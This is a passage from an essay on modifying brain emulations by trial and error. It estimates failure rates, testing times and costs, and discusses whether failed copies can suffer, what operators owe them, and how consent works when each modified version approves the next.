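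This could raise p if a shortage of expert labour was slowing the project. It would help less if the experts were waiting for trial results, because more researchers could not find out any sooner whether a copy will still be sane in five years. The argument also applies only once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, which is a long way off when emulation costs $20,000 or more an hour.

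Interactions between changes could instead lower the chance of success. An emulated brain may tolerate a few modifications and then cope less well with each new one, as Yudkowsky feared. Suppose that the first modification has a 50 per cent chance of success and that each accepted change lowers the next one's chance by a fifth. By the tenth step the chance would be below 7 per cent, and ten improvements would take about 67 trials on average, compared with 20 if the chance stayed at 50 per cent.

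Two changes could also conflict with each other. Ten modifications form 45 pairs, so if each pair had a 1 per cent chance of conflict, there would be a 36 per cent chance of at least one conflict. Testing each change separately on the original emulation would not reveal such conflicts. Testers would have to examine the combined result after every step, without relying on the modified emulation's opinion.

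Testing copies in parallel would save time but produce more failures. If experimenters ran 20 different modifications at once, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would work about 64 per cent of the time. But they would have to finish each batch before they could learn from it. Repeating batches until one contained a success would produce about 30 failures on average, compared with 19 if they ran the trials one at a time and stopped at the first success. Some batches would contain two or more successful modifications, though these might not work together.

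Hardware would limit the size of each batch. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100 chips, a batch of 20 would need 400,000. AI 2027 forecast a world stock equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so the batch would use 1 per cent of it.

### How animal trials and theory could help

Testing ideas on emulated mice could screen out many bad ones cheaply. A mouse brain has about 1/2,400 the volume of a human brain, so if computing costs scale with volume, running an emulated mouse would cost between $8 and $33 an hour. Running it for two years, about the lifespan of a laboratory mouse, would cost roughly as much as running a human emulation for seven hours.

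The benefit of trials in mice would depend on which failures they revealed. Of 100 proposed changes with the same illustrative mix as before, five would be sound in people, ten would do hidden harm and 85 would fail visibly. If 80 per cent of the sound changes, 80 per cent of those with hidden harm and 20 per cent of the visible failures passed the trials in mice, four sound changes, eight with hidden harm and 17 visible failures would remain. The success rate in human emulations would rise from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, and the number of failures for each success would fall from 19 to about six.

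Hidden harm would still be twice as common as success. If later tests caught 90 per cent of it, one in six accepted changes would be harmful, as before. Animal trials could therefore spare human emulations many obvious failures without making the final version any safer. To make it safer, the trials would have to detect the subtle changes in character that are hardest to see in a mouse.

Theory might help more with this part of the problem. Someone who knew why a change improved memory might also know which other circuits it would affect, and could reject it or look for damage there. If theory screened out half of the remaining changes with hidden harms and no sound ones, the harmful share of accepted changes would fall to one in 11, and the chance that all ten were sound would rise from 16 per cent to about 39 per cent. Screening by theory and screening in animals would complement each other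 only if they caught different mistakes. A theory based mainly on research in mice would tend to miss the same harms as tests in mice.

### Subjective time and money

Each trial takes subjective time, which is the time the emulation experiences. If each of 200 trials lasted 100 hours, the copies would experience 20,000 hours in total, or about two years and three months. At $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, the computing would cost $400 million to $1.6 billion. That is far less than a human scan would cost with present machines, but a substantial fraction of the $3–4 billion that faster expansion microscopes might cost.

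But 100 hours might reveal very little. Suppose that half of all hidden harms appear within two years and that the rest keep appearing at the same steady rate, so that half of the remainder appear in the next two years, and so on. A trial lasting T years would then catch a fraction

1 − 2^(−T/2)

of them. A 100-hour trial would catch about 0.4 per cent. Catching 90 per cent would take 6.6 years and catching 99 per cent would take 13.3. On these assumptions, a test that catches 99 per cent of harm is mostly a matter of patience.

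Operators could save money by running short trials first and continuing only with the copies that did well. Of 200 trials, about 30 would look successful after 100 hours, but harm would appear later in 20 of them. The ten successful copies would each have to run for the full 13.3 years. The other 20 would run for a little under three years on average, because operators would stop most of them once the harm appeared. The total would be about 190 years of subjective time, which would cost between $33 billion and $133 billion at human speed.

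Running the copies at five times human speed would cut the cost per subjective hour to a fifth, and the total cost of long trials to between $7 billion and $27 billion. An emulation that updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time would then have to finish each update in 20 microseconds. On 20,000 H100s, simulating the neurons would take about 11 of those microseconds, leaving some time to process synapses and exchange spikes. The same chips could not reach ten times human speed, because the whole update would have to finish in 10 microseconds.

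Testing would still take a long time, and running copies in parallel could not shorten it, because each modification has to pass its test before experimenters can safely build on it. Ten steps of 13.3 years each would take 133 years, or nearly 27 years at five times human speed. Experimenters could start the next step early and return to a backup if the last one turned out badly, but they would risk building several versions on a hidden fault.

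No practical test could rule out every late failure. Hanson suggested that an emulation might go mad, or gradually lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of subjective experience. He proposed continuing to use backups from before the age when problems begin. That might work for an emulation of a trained lawyer whose skills do not need updating, but it would be less useful for one whose enhanced abilities depended on what it had learned after the backup was made.

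### First attempts in other fields

Past attempts at brain emulation offer the nearest comparison for judging whether a low success rate is too pessimistic, and their record is poor. Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the brain of *C. elegans* without a working result. It also calls the Human Brain Project, for which the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about €1 billion from the European Union in 2013, a notorious failure. The essay is still optimistic because researchers now have much better data and tools. These attempts cannot supply a value for p because they aimed to copy a brain rather than improve one, but they do suggest that researchers could spend decades on the work needed before the first trial.

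Drug development provides better numbers. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo estimated in 2019 that 13.8 per cent of drug programmes that enter human trials end in approval, while the trade association BIO put the rate at 7.9 per cent for 2011 to 2020. That is about six to 12 failures for each approval, even though the drugs have already passed laboratory and animal tests. If modifications to emulations succeeded at the same rates, ten improvements would involve about 60 to 120 failures.

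Harmful effects of drugs can also get past careful testing. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported on 222 new medicines that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32 per cent, regulators later issued a serious new warning or safety notice, or the manufacturer withdrew the product for safety reasons. The first of these events typically came about four years after approval. Only three medicines left the market, so doctors could manage most of the problems.

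The comparison with drugs fails in several ways, some of which make it too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Many drugs fail because they do too little or because a company loses interest, so their failure rate overstates how often they do harm. But a drug acts on a brain that already works, and most of its effects wear off when the patient stops taking it. Regulators see how a drug affects hundreds or thousands of different people, whereas experimenters could test a modification on exact copies of the person it was meant for. They would learn more about that person from each trial, but less about whether the change would suit anyone else.

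Cloning is a more extreme case. To produce Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland fused udder cells from an adult ewe with eggs whose nuclei they had removed. Of the 277 fused eggs, 29 grew into embryos suitable for transfer to surrogate mothers, and one lamb was born alive. If every fused egg counts as a trial, 276 trials failed and one succeeded, a success rate of 0.36 per cent. A single success is weak evidence of the underlying rate, which could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 11,000 to one in 50.

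Cloners could also recognise success more easily than anyone modifying an emulation, since they wanted a healthy lamb and knew what one looked like. Most of their failures came early, when nearly 90 per cent of the fused eggs failed to become embryos the team could use. None of those could have felt anything. A modification that stopped an emulation from starting would be a similar loss. But an emulation that ran for 100 hours before its operators noticed that it was confused or in pain would be more like a lamb born ill. The number of failed trials alone does not show how many would be of that kind.

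## What is owed to emulations that go wrong

A failed trial wastes money and computing time, and if emulations can suffer, it may also injure someone. In *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, Sloat quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects experimental alterations to leave emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill in most cases". If he is right, operators would often have to decide what they owe an emulation they have damaged.

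### Whether an emulation could suffer

Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, expect a faithful emulation to feel pain if its donor could. Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment about a patient who has toothache. Surgeons replace her neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that her tooth hurts. If chips cannot support experience, either her consciousness vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular neuron, or it fades while she sincerely reports that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe. People with certain brain injuries can be sincerely wrong about their own experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see, but they show other signs of confusion, whereas this patient would reason as well as ever.

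In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept the functionalist conclusion and add the moral principle that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes a more direct argument by Tyler Bancroft. Bancroft argues that brain cells obey the laws of physics, that equations can describe them to any degree of precision, and that computers can solve those equations, so we have to consider that a simulated brain might be conscious. His argument establishes less than Chalmers's would, because it shows only that a computer could calculate what a brain does.

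The philosopher John Searle denied that calculation is enough for understanding, and pointed out that a simulated fire burns nothing down. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. He doesn't understand his answers, but they satisfy the people outside. In Searle's version for simulated brains, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one valve for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

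Functionalists reply that the man is only one part of the system, like a single neuron, so we can't conclude anything about the whole from his ignorance. They add that a simulated calculation still gives the right answer, and they think minds are more like calculations than fires. No experiment has settled the dispute. Anders Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that asking a human emulation whether it was in pain would provide philosophically relevant information. But an emulation that faithfully copied its donor's behaviour would give the same answer whether or not it felt anything.

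In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) argues that uncertainty calls for care. He imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release poison gas. One thinks he hears knocking inside but admits that it might be the wind, and the other tells him to stop wasting time. Releasing the gas would be reckless even if the building turned out to be empty. The comparison is imperfect because the exterminators could open the door and look. Nobody knows how to check whether an emulation has experiences, so its operators would have to take precautions indefinitely, some of them expensive.

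### Sandberg's principle of analogy

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's advice to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and to treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail.

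Evidence can override the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest the emulation was not a close copy. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also mean the emulation was unconscious, though he found that case more worrying.

Anders Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, which would omit the signals that correspond to pain. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that he also wants them to have a good quality of life, which might require a more interesting simulated world. But painkillers would sometimes defeat the purpose of a trial. If experimenters switched off pain in an emulated "Doogie" mouse, for example, they would miss its greater sensitivity to pain. Blocking pain also would not prevent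 fear or confusion.

Bostrom suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research, which are to replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less suffering. Screening modifications in mice would spare human emulations many failures, but on the principle of analogy the mice count morally too. In the earlier illustration, trials in mice stopped 71 of every 100 proposed changes, and some of those would have hurt the mice.

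For human emulations, Sandberg starts from what we owe a living person in the same condition. If doctors may not end the life of a patient with a certain kind of brain damage, operators may not shut down an emulation with the same damage. He recognises that this could produce many "emulation 'patients'", as BioEdge quotes him, who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. He also proposes strict privacy and legal protection for emulations, or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware might help enforce these rights.

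### Deleting, pausing, repairing or continuing

Operators could delete a failed copy, pause it, try to repair it or keep it running. The best choice depends on how it failed.

A copy that never starts working has the weakest claim to care, because if its neurons stay silent, there is probably nobody to harm. Operators could record their changes and delete the copy, or repair the fault and start again. But a copy that cannot function might still have experiences. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, who spends a long stage able to do almost no useful work but plausibly having disjointed sensations and emotions, like someone dreaming or psychotic. If operators could not rule this out, they should pause the copy and study its stored state. Replaying the trial to observe the fault again would add to any suffering, because Bostrom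 and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one.

Many people live well with disabilities, so impairment alone is no reason to delete a copy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Gizmodo quotes, objects to creating the impairment. He compares the first conscious machines to infants whom researchers deliberately engineer to have mental deficits. Once an impaired copy exists, Sandberg's analogy implies that operators should look after it. Reversing the modification might not cure it, because the rest of its brain would have adapted to the change. At the computing costs estimated earlier, running one copy at human speed would cost $175 million to $700 million a year. If a tenth of the 190 failures in the earlier illustration needed this care, running them would cost at least $3.3 billion a year.

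Pausing an impaired copy would be much cheaper, but someone would need a duty to restart it once a repair was available or computing was affordable. *Killed by bad philosophy* describes an operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain to 10°C, so that its neurons stop communicating, and expect the patient to wake as if from an anaesthetic. If nobody rewarmed the patient, the operation would be a killing. Pausing an emulation indefinitely is similarly close to deleting it. Live Science reports that it is unclear whether researchers may store damaged emulations while they try to make a better version.

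Operators should pause a distressed copy first and decide what to do afterwards. If it was running at five times human speed, an hour of discussion would mean five hours of distress for the copy. Once it was paused, operators could look for a repair, such as correcting an overactive circuit. If the copy was distressed about something real, such as being trapped in a laboratory, editing away its objection would be closer to silencing it than to treating it. Running it again without a repair would be hard to justify unless it wanted to continue. If no repair seemed possible, deleting the copy might be kinder than restarting it, and might be safer than storing it, because someone could steal the file and run it.

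A copy with altered values may be healthy, happy and unwilling to change back. To repair it, operators would have to impose values it now rejects. If the change is harmless, such as losing interest in the donor's religion, they have little justification for interfering. If the change is dangerous, they might claim self-defence. Bradley and Saad reject that defence when developers knowingly created the danger, and they compare destroying an emulation for what it might do to assassinating scientists who could misuse their abilities. Their objection has less force against a pause, which protects other people without destroying the copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe compensation to minds it restricts for public safety, and that it could preserve copies of those minds so that they can benefit later.

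### A lost day or a death

An operator who has a backup might deny that deleting an emulation kills anyone, because the restored emulation would lose only its memories of the day of the trial. Sandberg took a middle position when he told Live Science that death is bad partly because it irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity, whereas an emulation restored without its latest memories has suffered only a "partial death".

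Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, which Sloat describes, helps to explain the disagreement. Cerullo holds that a person continues wherever their psychological structure does, so one person can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. The restored backup is then the same person who entered the trial, but it does not continue the life that the failed copy led after the branch. Before the trial, an emulation could reasonably expect to survive. A copy that learned halfway through the trial that it had an hour left would have less reason to feel reassured, because whoever woke from the backup would not remember that hour.

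Deleting an emulation after a short run seems much like losing the memory of a day. Doctors sometimes give patients a sedative that leaves them awake during a procedure but unable to remember it afterwards, and nobody thinks the patient has died. The patient keeps the same brain, which may retain traces of the experience, but it would be odd if a few traces made the difference between forgetting and dying.

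The comparison becomes less convincing as the run gets longer. Deletion after 100 hours would erase about four days. After 13.3 years, the time needed to catch 99 per cent of hidden harm under the earlier assumptions, a copy might have changed its opinions, learned a profession and fallen in love. If a woman died at 40 and was replaced by a copy of her at 26, the copy would not know the man she had married at 30.

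A modification that changes what a copy cares about makes it substantially different from its backup within the first minute, while an unmodified copy might hardly differ from its backup after a month of routine work. So a copy's claim against deletion depends on how much of it exists nowhere else. This raises a moral problem for careful testing, because the long trials that reveal the most hidden harm also produce the failed copies that would lose the most if deleted. Operators could avoid that loss by storing every failed copy, but they would accumulate an archive of people waiting for treatment.

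### Emma and the enhancement laboratory

In Bradley and Saad's story, a company builds Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error over millions of subjective years. To test whether she will put human interests first, it stages crises and lets her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and alters her again. Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways: by creating her for its own ends, destroying versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her without consent, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her a political voice.

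They are mainly concerned with making artificial minds safe, and they do not claim that Emma's treatment is typical or that nobody could do better. But people running enhancement trials would have reasons to do some of the same things. They would be tempted to deceive a clever copy to stop it from tailoring its answers, and might want to monitor its thoughts to detect value drift. The trials could involve far less subjective time than Emma's development, perhaps only a few years in total if each trial was short. However, each copy would begin as an adult with a lifetime of memories, and might understand from the start what was happening to it.

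Bradley and Saad argue that a developer cannot make up for the harm by providing a good life later. They cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her. They add that a thief cannot make amends by giving a generous present to a stranger. This is a serious problem for enhancement by trial and error, because the copies that fail and the copy that succeeds have separate lives once they diverge. If the twentieth copy is brilliant and contented, the other 19 do not benefit. Whether the person they were copied from could accept the risk on their behalf is a question about consent.

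### Adding up short lives

Even if emulations are unlikely to be conscious, the possible suffering of many copies can add up. Suppose that 100 projects each make ten improvements at a 5 per cent success rate, which leaves 19,000 failed copies, and that half of these spend 100 hours in distress. Suppose also that there is only a one in ten chance that emulations are conscious. If q is that chance, n is the number of distressed copies and t is the time each spends in distress, the expected amount of suffering is

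q × n × t = 0.1 × 9,500 × 100 = 95,000 hours,

or nearly 11 years. By this measure, the trials would be as bad as putting 950 living people through four days of distress each. However, the chances are not independent, since the copies are all the same kind of system. There is a nine in ten chance that none of them suffers and a one in ten chance that they suffer for 108 years between them.

One objection to this method is that it can make almost anything look terrible. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that very simple software could be conscious to some degree. Even a one in a billion chance that a spreadsheet feels pain would matter a great deal if there were enough spreadsheets. The objection is weaker for human emulations, because serious philosophers think emulations would probably be conscious.

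It is also unclear how to count minds. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* considers two identical minds with identical histories. If we treat each pair of matching parts as one larger part, the larger parts form a third system with the same organisation. Functionalism then seems to imply that there are three minds when there are only two. This puzzle concerns exact duplicates, so it affects repeated runs of the same trial more than trials of different modifications.

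Other critics reject adding up suffering across lives, because nobody would experience all 108 years. This is a good reply to the claim that enough mild headaches could be worse than a death. But each distressed copy would suffer for four days, which is serious on its own.

Adding up harms and benefits can also justify too much. If a happy year counts as much as a distressed one, 200 happy years for one enhanced emulation would outweigh the 108 years of distress. The chance of consciousness would make no difference, since it applies equally to both. Bradley and Saad's point about the thief suggests that this total could not justify the trials. The calculation is a better reason to take an unlikely harm seriously than to accept it in exchange for a larger benefit.

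### Who would protect an emulation

An emulation's treatment depends on whoever controls its computer. Chomanski borrows a definition under which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. B is less vulnerable if other people can meet the need, the need is less important, or rules limit A's discretion. An emulation may depend on its operator for its survival and its whole environment, much as a small child depends on its parents. The emulation did not choose this dependence and, unlike the child, might never outgrow it.

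Chomanski tests whether it is wrong to create such a being by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar. Balthasar would control a device in the child's body that could change the child's personality or kill it. He could rightly accept the offer if everyone in his world were perfectly just, but not if everyone were cruel. Most real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski looks for institutions that would give them a selfish reason to protect emulations.

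Chomanski doubts that the usual safeguards would work. Interest groups could capture a licensing board. Several studies have found that child protection investigations do not improve children's wellbeing, and there is little good evidence that research ethics committees protect the people in experiments. America's Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that researchers use most. Sandberg's legal safeguards would also need officials to enforce them, and officials can be as selfish or ignorant as anyone else. Voters could challenge those officials, but Chomanski suspects that few would bother.

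He prefers competition. Emulations could use their earnings to hire protection agencies and switch to a rival if unhappy, or choose among countries that wanted their taxes. This might work well for successful emulations, but a copy too confused to work could not pay. A copy that ran for 100 hours in a closed laboratory might never find out that it could hire anyone.

Failed copies, like emulated animals, could not hire an agency. For animals, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue abusive owners and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in abuse, though companies that insured the owners might help limit it. The insurers would also have a reason to insist that laboratories pause distressed copies quickly.

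Outsiders would need evidence before they could sue. Bostrom and Shulman propose an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds, with the power to inspect privately owned computers. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then discards its memories of the inspection to protect the owner's privacy. They suggest publishing its source code so that everyone concerned could check how it works. That would partly answer Chomanski's worry about trusting the enforcers, though people would still have to act on the inspector's reports.

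## Consent when each version decides for the next

Consent is a large part of what makes risky experiments on competent adults acceptable. Getting from a scan to an altered mind would require consent from the donor to the scan, from the emulation to being copied and tested, and from each modified version to the next change. The donor personally takes the risk of the scan, but at the later stages the mind that consents may be quite different from the mind that lives with the result.

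### Whether the donor survives the scan

The donor is a living adult who can ask questions and refuse. But nobody can tell them whether a destructive scan is more like an operation or like death, and Chalmers gives an argument for each answer.

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a man called Dave without harming him, then run an emulation of it. Dave goes home to his family, and the emulation seems to be someone else. If the emulation is not Dave while Dave is alive, it is hard to see why destroying his brain would make it Dave. Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he should still be Dave after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial. If he can survive replacement over years, he can presumably survive it over hours or seconds, and an instant replacement does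 not seem very different.

An optimist can reply to the first argument that Dave's life branches, so he survives as both the man and the emulation. A pessimist can reply to the second that a person survives the move from one body to another only because of the intermediate stages. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends a view of this kind, on which people could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. The difference is immanent causation, which roughly means that a thing's earlier states directly produce its own later ones. Other philosophers doubt that anyone would survive either procedure.

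Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 professional philosophers considered a similar case, a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies. Chalmers is reasonably confident of survival only with gradual replacement, which would not be an option for a donor whose brain has to be sliced.

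### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that donors should refuse uploading even if they think they would probably survive. He calls this Searle's Wager, because it relies on the possibility that John Searle is right and computers cannot think. A person who accepts either gains much greater abilities or dies and leaves behind a machine that feels nothing, while a person who refuses stays alive and can still have modest enhancements to their brain. Agar thinks a 20 per cent chance of death, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

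Let M be the value that someone places on staying alive with modest enhancements, U the value of a successful upload, and q the chance that uploading is death, which counts as zero. Uploading is the better bet only if

(1 − q)U > M.

If q is 0.2, U has to be more than 1.25 times M. U could easily exceed that if emulation brings a far longer life, so the wager depends on showing that U is not much greater than M. Agar points out that most people would rather have a one in ten chance of $1 million than a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million satisfies so many of their desires. He expects modest enhancements to satisfy many desires too, by giving people longer, healthier lives and making languages easy to learn. Greater enhancement might also remove desires that people now want to keep. He suspects that most parents would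 find the prospect of no longer caring about their children as chilling as being unable to protect them.

A healthy person could reasonably refuse on these grounds. For someone about to die, M is close to zero and almost any chance of survival is worth taking. Agar accepts this exception but expects few people to need it, because he thinks medicine will greatly extend life before uploading becomes possible. If uploading comes before those medical advances, the first volunteers will probably be people with little time left.

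In *Searle's wager*, Levy replies that a rule against doing anything that might cause death cannot guide action, because it would forbid too many things that people sensibly do. He also thinks the chance of death is lower than Agar supposes. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Levy takes no side on whether uploading would be rational. His first objection works against the claim that any chance of death is too much, but Agar concedes that a tiny chance would not be enough to rule out uploading. They still disagree about the size of q, the chance of death, which nobody can measure. Evidence from earlier donors could not help, since their emulations would report survival whether or not the donors had survived.

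A donor's consent would therefore be voluntary but uninformed about the most important risk. Doctors accept similar consent when a dying patient asks for an untried treatment, and it seems good enough for a risk to the donor's own life.

### Agreeing on behalf of copies

The same consent might also have to cover the lives of many copies. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that scanning one person and copying the result many times would probably be cheaper than scanning many people. In the earlier illustration, 190 copies of a single donor might fail before researchers found ten improvements.

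One of the two defences of the practice in IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* is consent by proxy. Nobody can consent to being created, so an ethics committee could consent on their behalf, as parents do when a newborn baby needs experimental treatment. The committee must put the patient's interests ahead of the experiment's success. That would be hard in an enhancement trial, because a healthy copy has no illness to treat, unlike a sick baby who may benefit from an untried treatment. A committee that put the copy's interests first would rarely approve a modification with a one in 20 chance of success.

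The other defence is that donor and copy are the same person, so the donor may authorise changes to the copy just as people authorise plastic surgery on themselves. Even if that is true, the copy can still object, just as a patient who agrees to surgery on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday.

Research ethics protects that freedom. The Nuremberg Code, set out by American judges in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, lets people in an experiment end it if they feel unable to go on. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki lets them withdraw at any time without reprisal. But unlike someone who leaves a drug trial and goes home, a copy that left a modification trial would need a computer to live on. If ten of 200 copies withdrew, running them at human speed would cost at least $1.75 billion a year at the prices estimated earlier. The laboratory could offer to pause them instead, but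 they would hardly be free to leave if the only way out were indefinite unconsciousness.

A donor might try, in advance, to sign away their copies' right to refuse. Some people with bipolar disorder make "Ulysses contracts", which ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. These contracts override a person's refusal for their own benefit when illness is distorting their judgment, but an agreement binding copies would override the refusal of minds that might be lucid, mainly for the benefit of whoever wanted the enhancement.

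Dementia raises a similar dispute. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, cite Walsh's argument that the disease changes people's outlook so deeply that their earlier instructions should carry little or no weight. Many people would disagree, since they write such instructions because they expect to lose the ability to decide. That reason does not apply to a copy that can still decide for itself.

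Donors could make better use of advance agreements by using them to bind the laboratory. Chomanski suggests that if uploading preserves identity, people could arrange before the scan to hire protection for their emulated lives. A contract could also guarantee each copy's right to withdraw and set aside money to keep it running after it withdraws.

The copy itself is still the best source of consent. Operators could start it before making any changes, tell it that it is the test copy and ask whether it wants to continue. Its answer might differ from the one the emulation gave a few minutes earlier, because the emulation knew then that one unmodified version would carry on safely, and the copy now knows that it is not that version.

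### Choosing those who will say yes

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey of 1,007 people, found the least moral approval of uploading among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. The people most willing to be scanned might therefore have unusual attitudes to their own survival, and each copy would start with the same attitudes. A laboratory might prefer a donor who did not mind deletion. That donor's consent could be sincere, but it would be weaker evidence of what a copy wanted if the copy's feelings had changed since the scan.

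Backups would let operators select for agreement, which hospitals cannot do with patients. If an emulation refused, operators could restart it from a moment before the question and ask again with different wording, or restart it from a time when it was in a better mood. Even with only a 5 per cent chance of agreeing each time, it would very probably agree within 59 attempts. It would remember only the last conversation, and the signed form would not show the earlier refusals. To prevent this, laboratories would have to record every request and treat the first answer as final.

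A series of modifications could select for agreement even if nobody intended it. A version that refused the next trial would drop out, and the operators would continue from one that agreed. After ten steps, every version they had kept would have consented, even if some modifications had made the emulation less able to refuse. A modification that made it more obedient might also look like a success, because an obedient emulation is easier to work with. Operators would need to test for obedience separately and count any unexplained increase as a failure.

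### Choosing an unfamiliar mind

Even an emulation that was free to refuse might not understand what it was agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, some of which both teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. One of her examples is having a child. Prospective parents can read about it and talk to other parents, but they cannot know what it will be like for them, and their preferences will probably have changed by the time they find out.

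Lyreskog and McKeown apply the idea to enhancement. They call a choice rational if the person makes it by comparing how well each option is likely to satisfy their own preferences. They imagine a game show contestant choosing between a fluffy orange box and a shiny purple one, knowing only that one contains more money. The contestant knows several facts about the boxes, but none of them helps with the choice. Someone considering a huge increase in intelligence is in much the same position, since nobody has ever had an IQ of 500.

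They do not conclude that society should ban such enhancements, since people are free to become parents without knowing what parenthood will be like. They also allow that someone could rationally choose an enhancement to explore a new state of mind. A curious emulation could therefore accept an enhancement knowing that it could not predict what the result would be like. It would have more trouble giving informed consent if it wanted to get better at pursuing what it already valued, because it could not tell whether it would still value those things afterwards.

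Unlike a prospective parent, an emulation could modify a copy of itself and talk to it before deciding. Other people's reports are a limited guide. Lyreskog and McKeown note that seeing the Earth from space still transforms astronauts who have heard about it from their predecessors, and that Buzz Aldrin returned from the Moon without a sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism. A modified copy would be a better guide because it would remember being the person who was asking. It could report whether it slept well or found mathematics easier, but it would judge whether the change had been worthwhile by its new preferences.

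### Approval after the change

The modification might have produced those preferences, so a contented copy could still have been harmed. In the earlier illustration, 50 of 1,000 trials produce sound modifications and 100 produce modifications with hidden harm. If 95 per cent of the copies in each group approved of their modification, about 143 copies would approve. Two in three of those would have hidden harm, the same proportion as among all 150, so their approval would provide no evidence that the changes were sound.

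A complaint from a modified copy would be more informative than its approval, because the modification could have made it prefer to stay as it is. If it still asks its operators to change it back, something has probably gone wrong. Operators should therefore take objections very seriously and treat approval only as permission to continue.

### Thirty small steps

Small modifications might avoid some of these problems, because each version could imagine the next fairly well. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) accepts Agar's objections to sudden, radical change but argues that humanity could reach the same abilities through a series of moderate enhancements, each becoming normal before the next began. Long pauses between enhancements would give people time to reconsider and stop. The final result would seem radical only to someone who had never been enhanced.

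However, each version might approve of the next even though the first would reject the last. A medical researcher, for example, might become a donor because she wants to cure her daughter's disease. Her fifth version enjoys company a little less and gets more done. The twelfth finds the mathematics behind the disease more interesting than the disease. By the twentieth she seldom calls her daughter, and the thirtieth works only on pure mathematics and thinks of the daughter as someone an earlier version knew. Each version regards the latest change as slight and worth the extra ability, but the woman who agreed to the scan would have been horrified by the thirtieth.

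Suppose that each version keeps a share r of whatever remains of the original's priorities. After n steps the share left is

rⁿ.

If each version keeps 97 per cent of the previous version's priorities, about 40 per cent of the original's priorities remain after thirty steps (0.97³⁰). Suppose each version approves any successor that keeps at least 90 per cent of its predecessor's priorities. Each version would approve the next, but if the original applied the same standard to its own priorities, it would reject the fourth version, which keeps only 88.5 per cent of them.

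| Share kept at each step | Share left after 10 steps | Share left after 30 steps | First version to keep less than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 3rd |
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 4th |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 11th |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 106th |

The calculation assumes that lost priorities never return and that all are equally at risk. If half were unaffected by any modification, and the other half lost 6 per cent of its remaining priorities at each step, about 58 per cent of the total would remain after thirty steps. Whether that was acceptable would depend on which ones were lost. The researcher might not mind a change in her taste in music. To keep 90 per cent of all her priorities through thirty steps, each step would have to preserve about 99.65 per cent. On a list of 100 priorities, that means losing about one every three steps, which could easily be less than the ordinary variation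 in her answers from week to week.

Chalmers thinks people could survive a complete overhaul of their minds if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. He may be right, because if the second version is the same person as the first, and the third is the same person as the second, then the third is the same person as the first. Approval does not carry over in this way, so the researcher might survive all thirty modifications and become someone she would have refused to become at the start.

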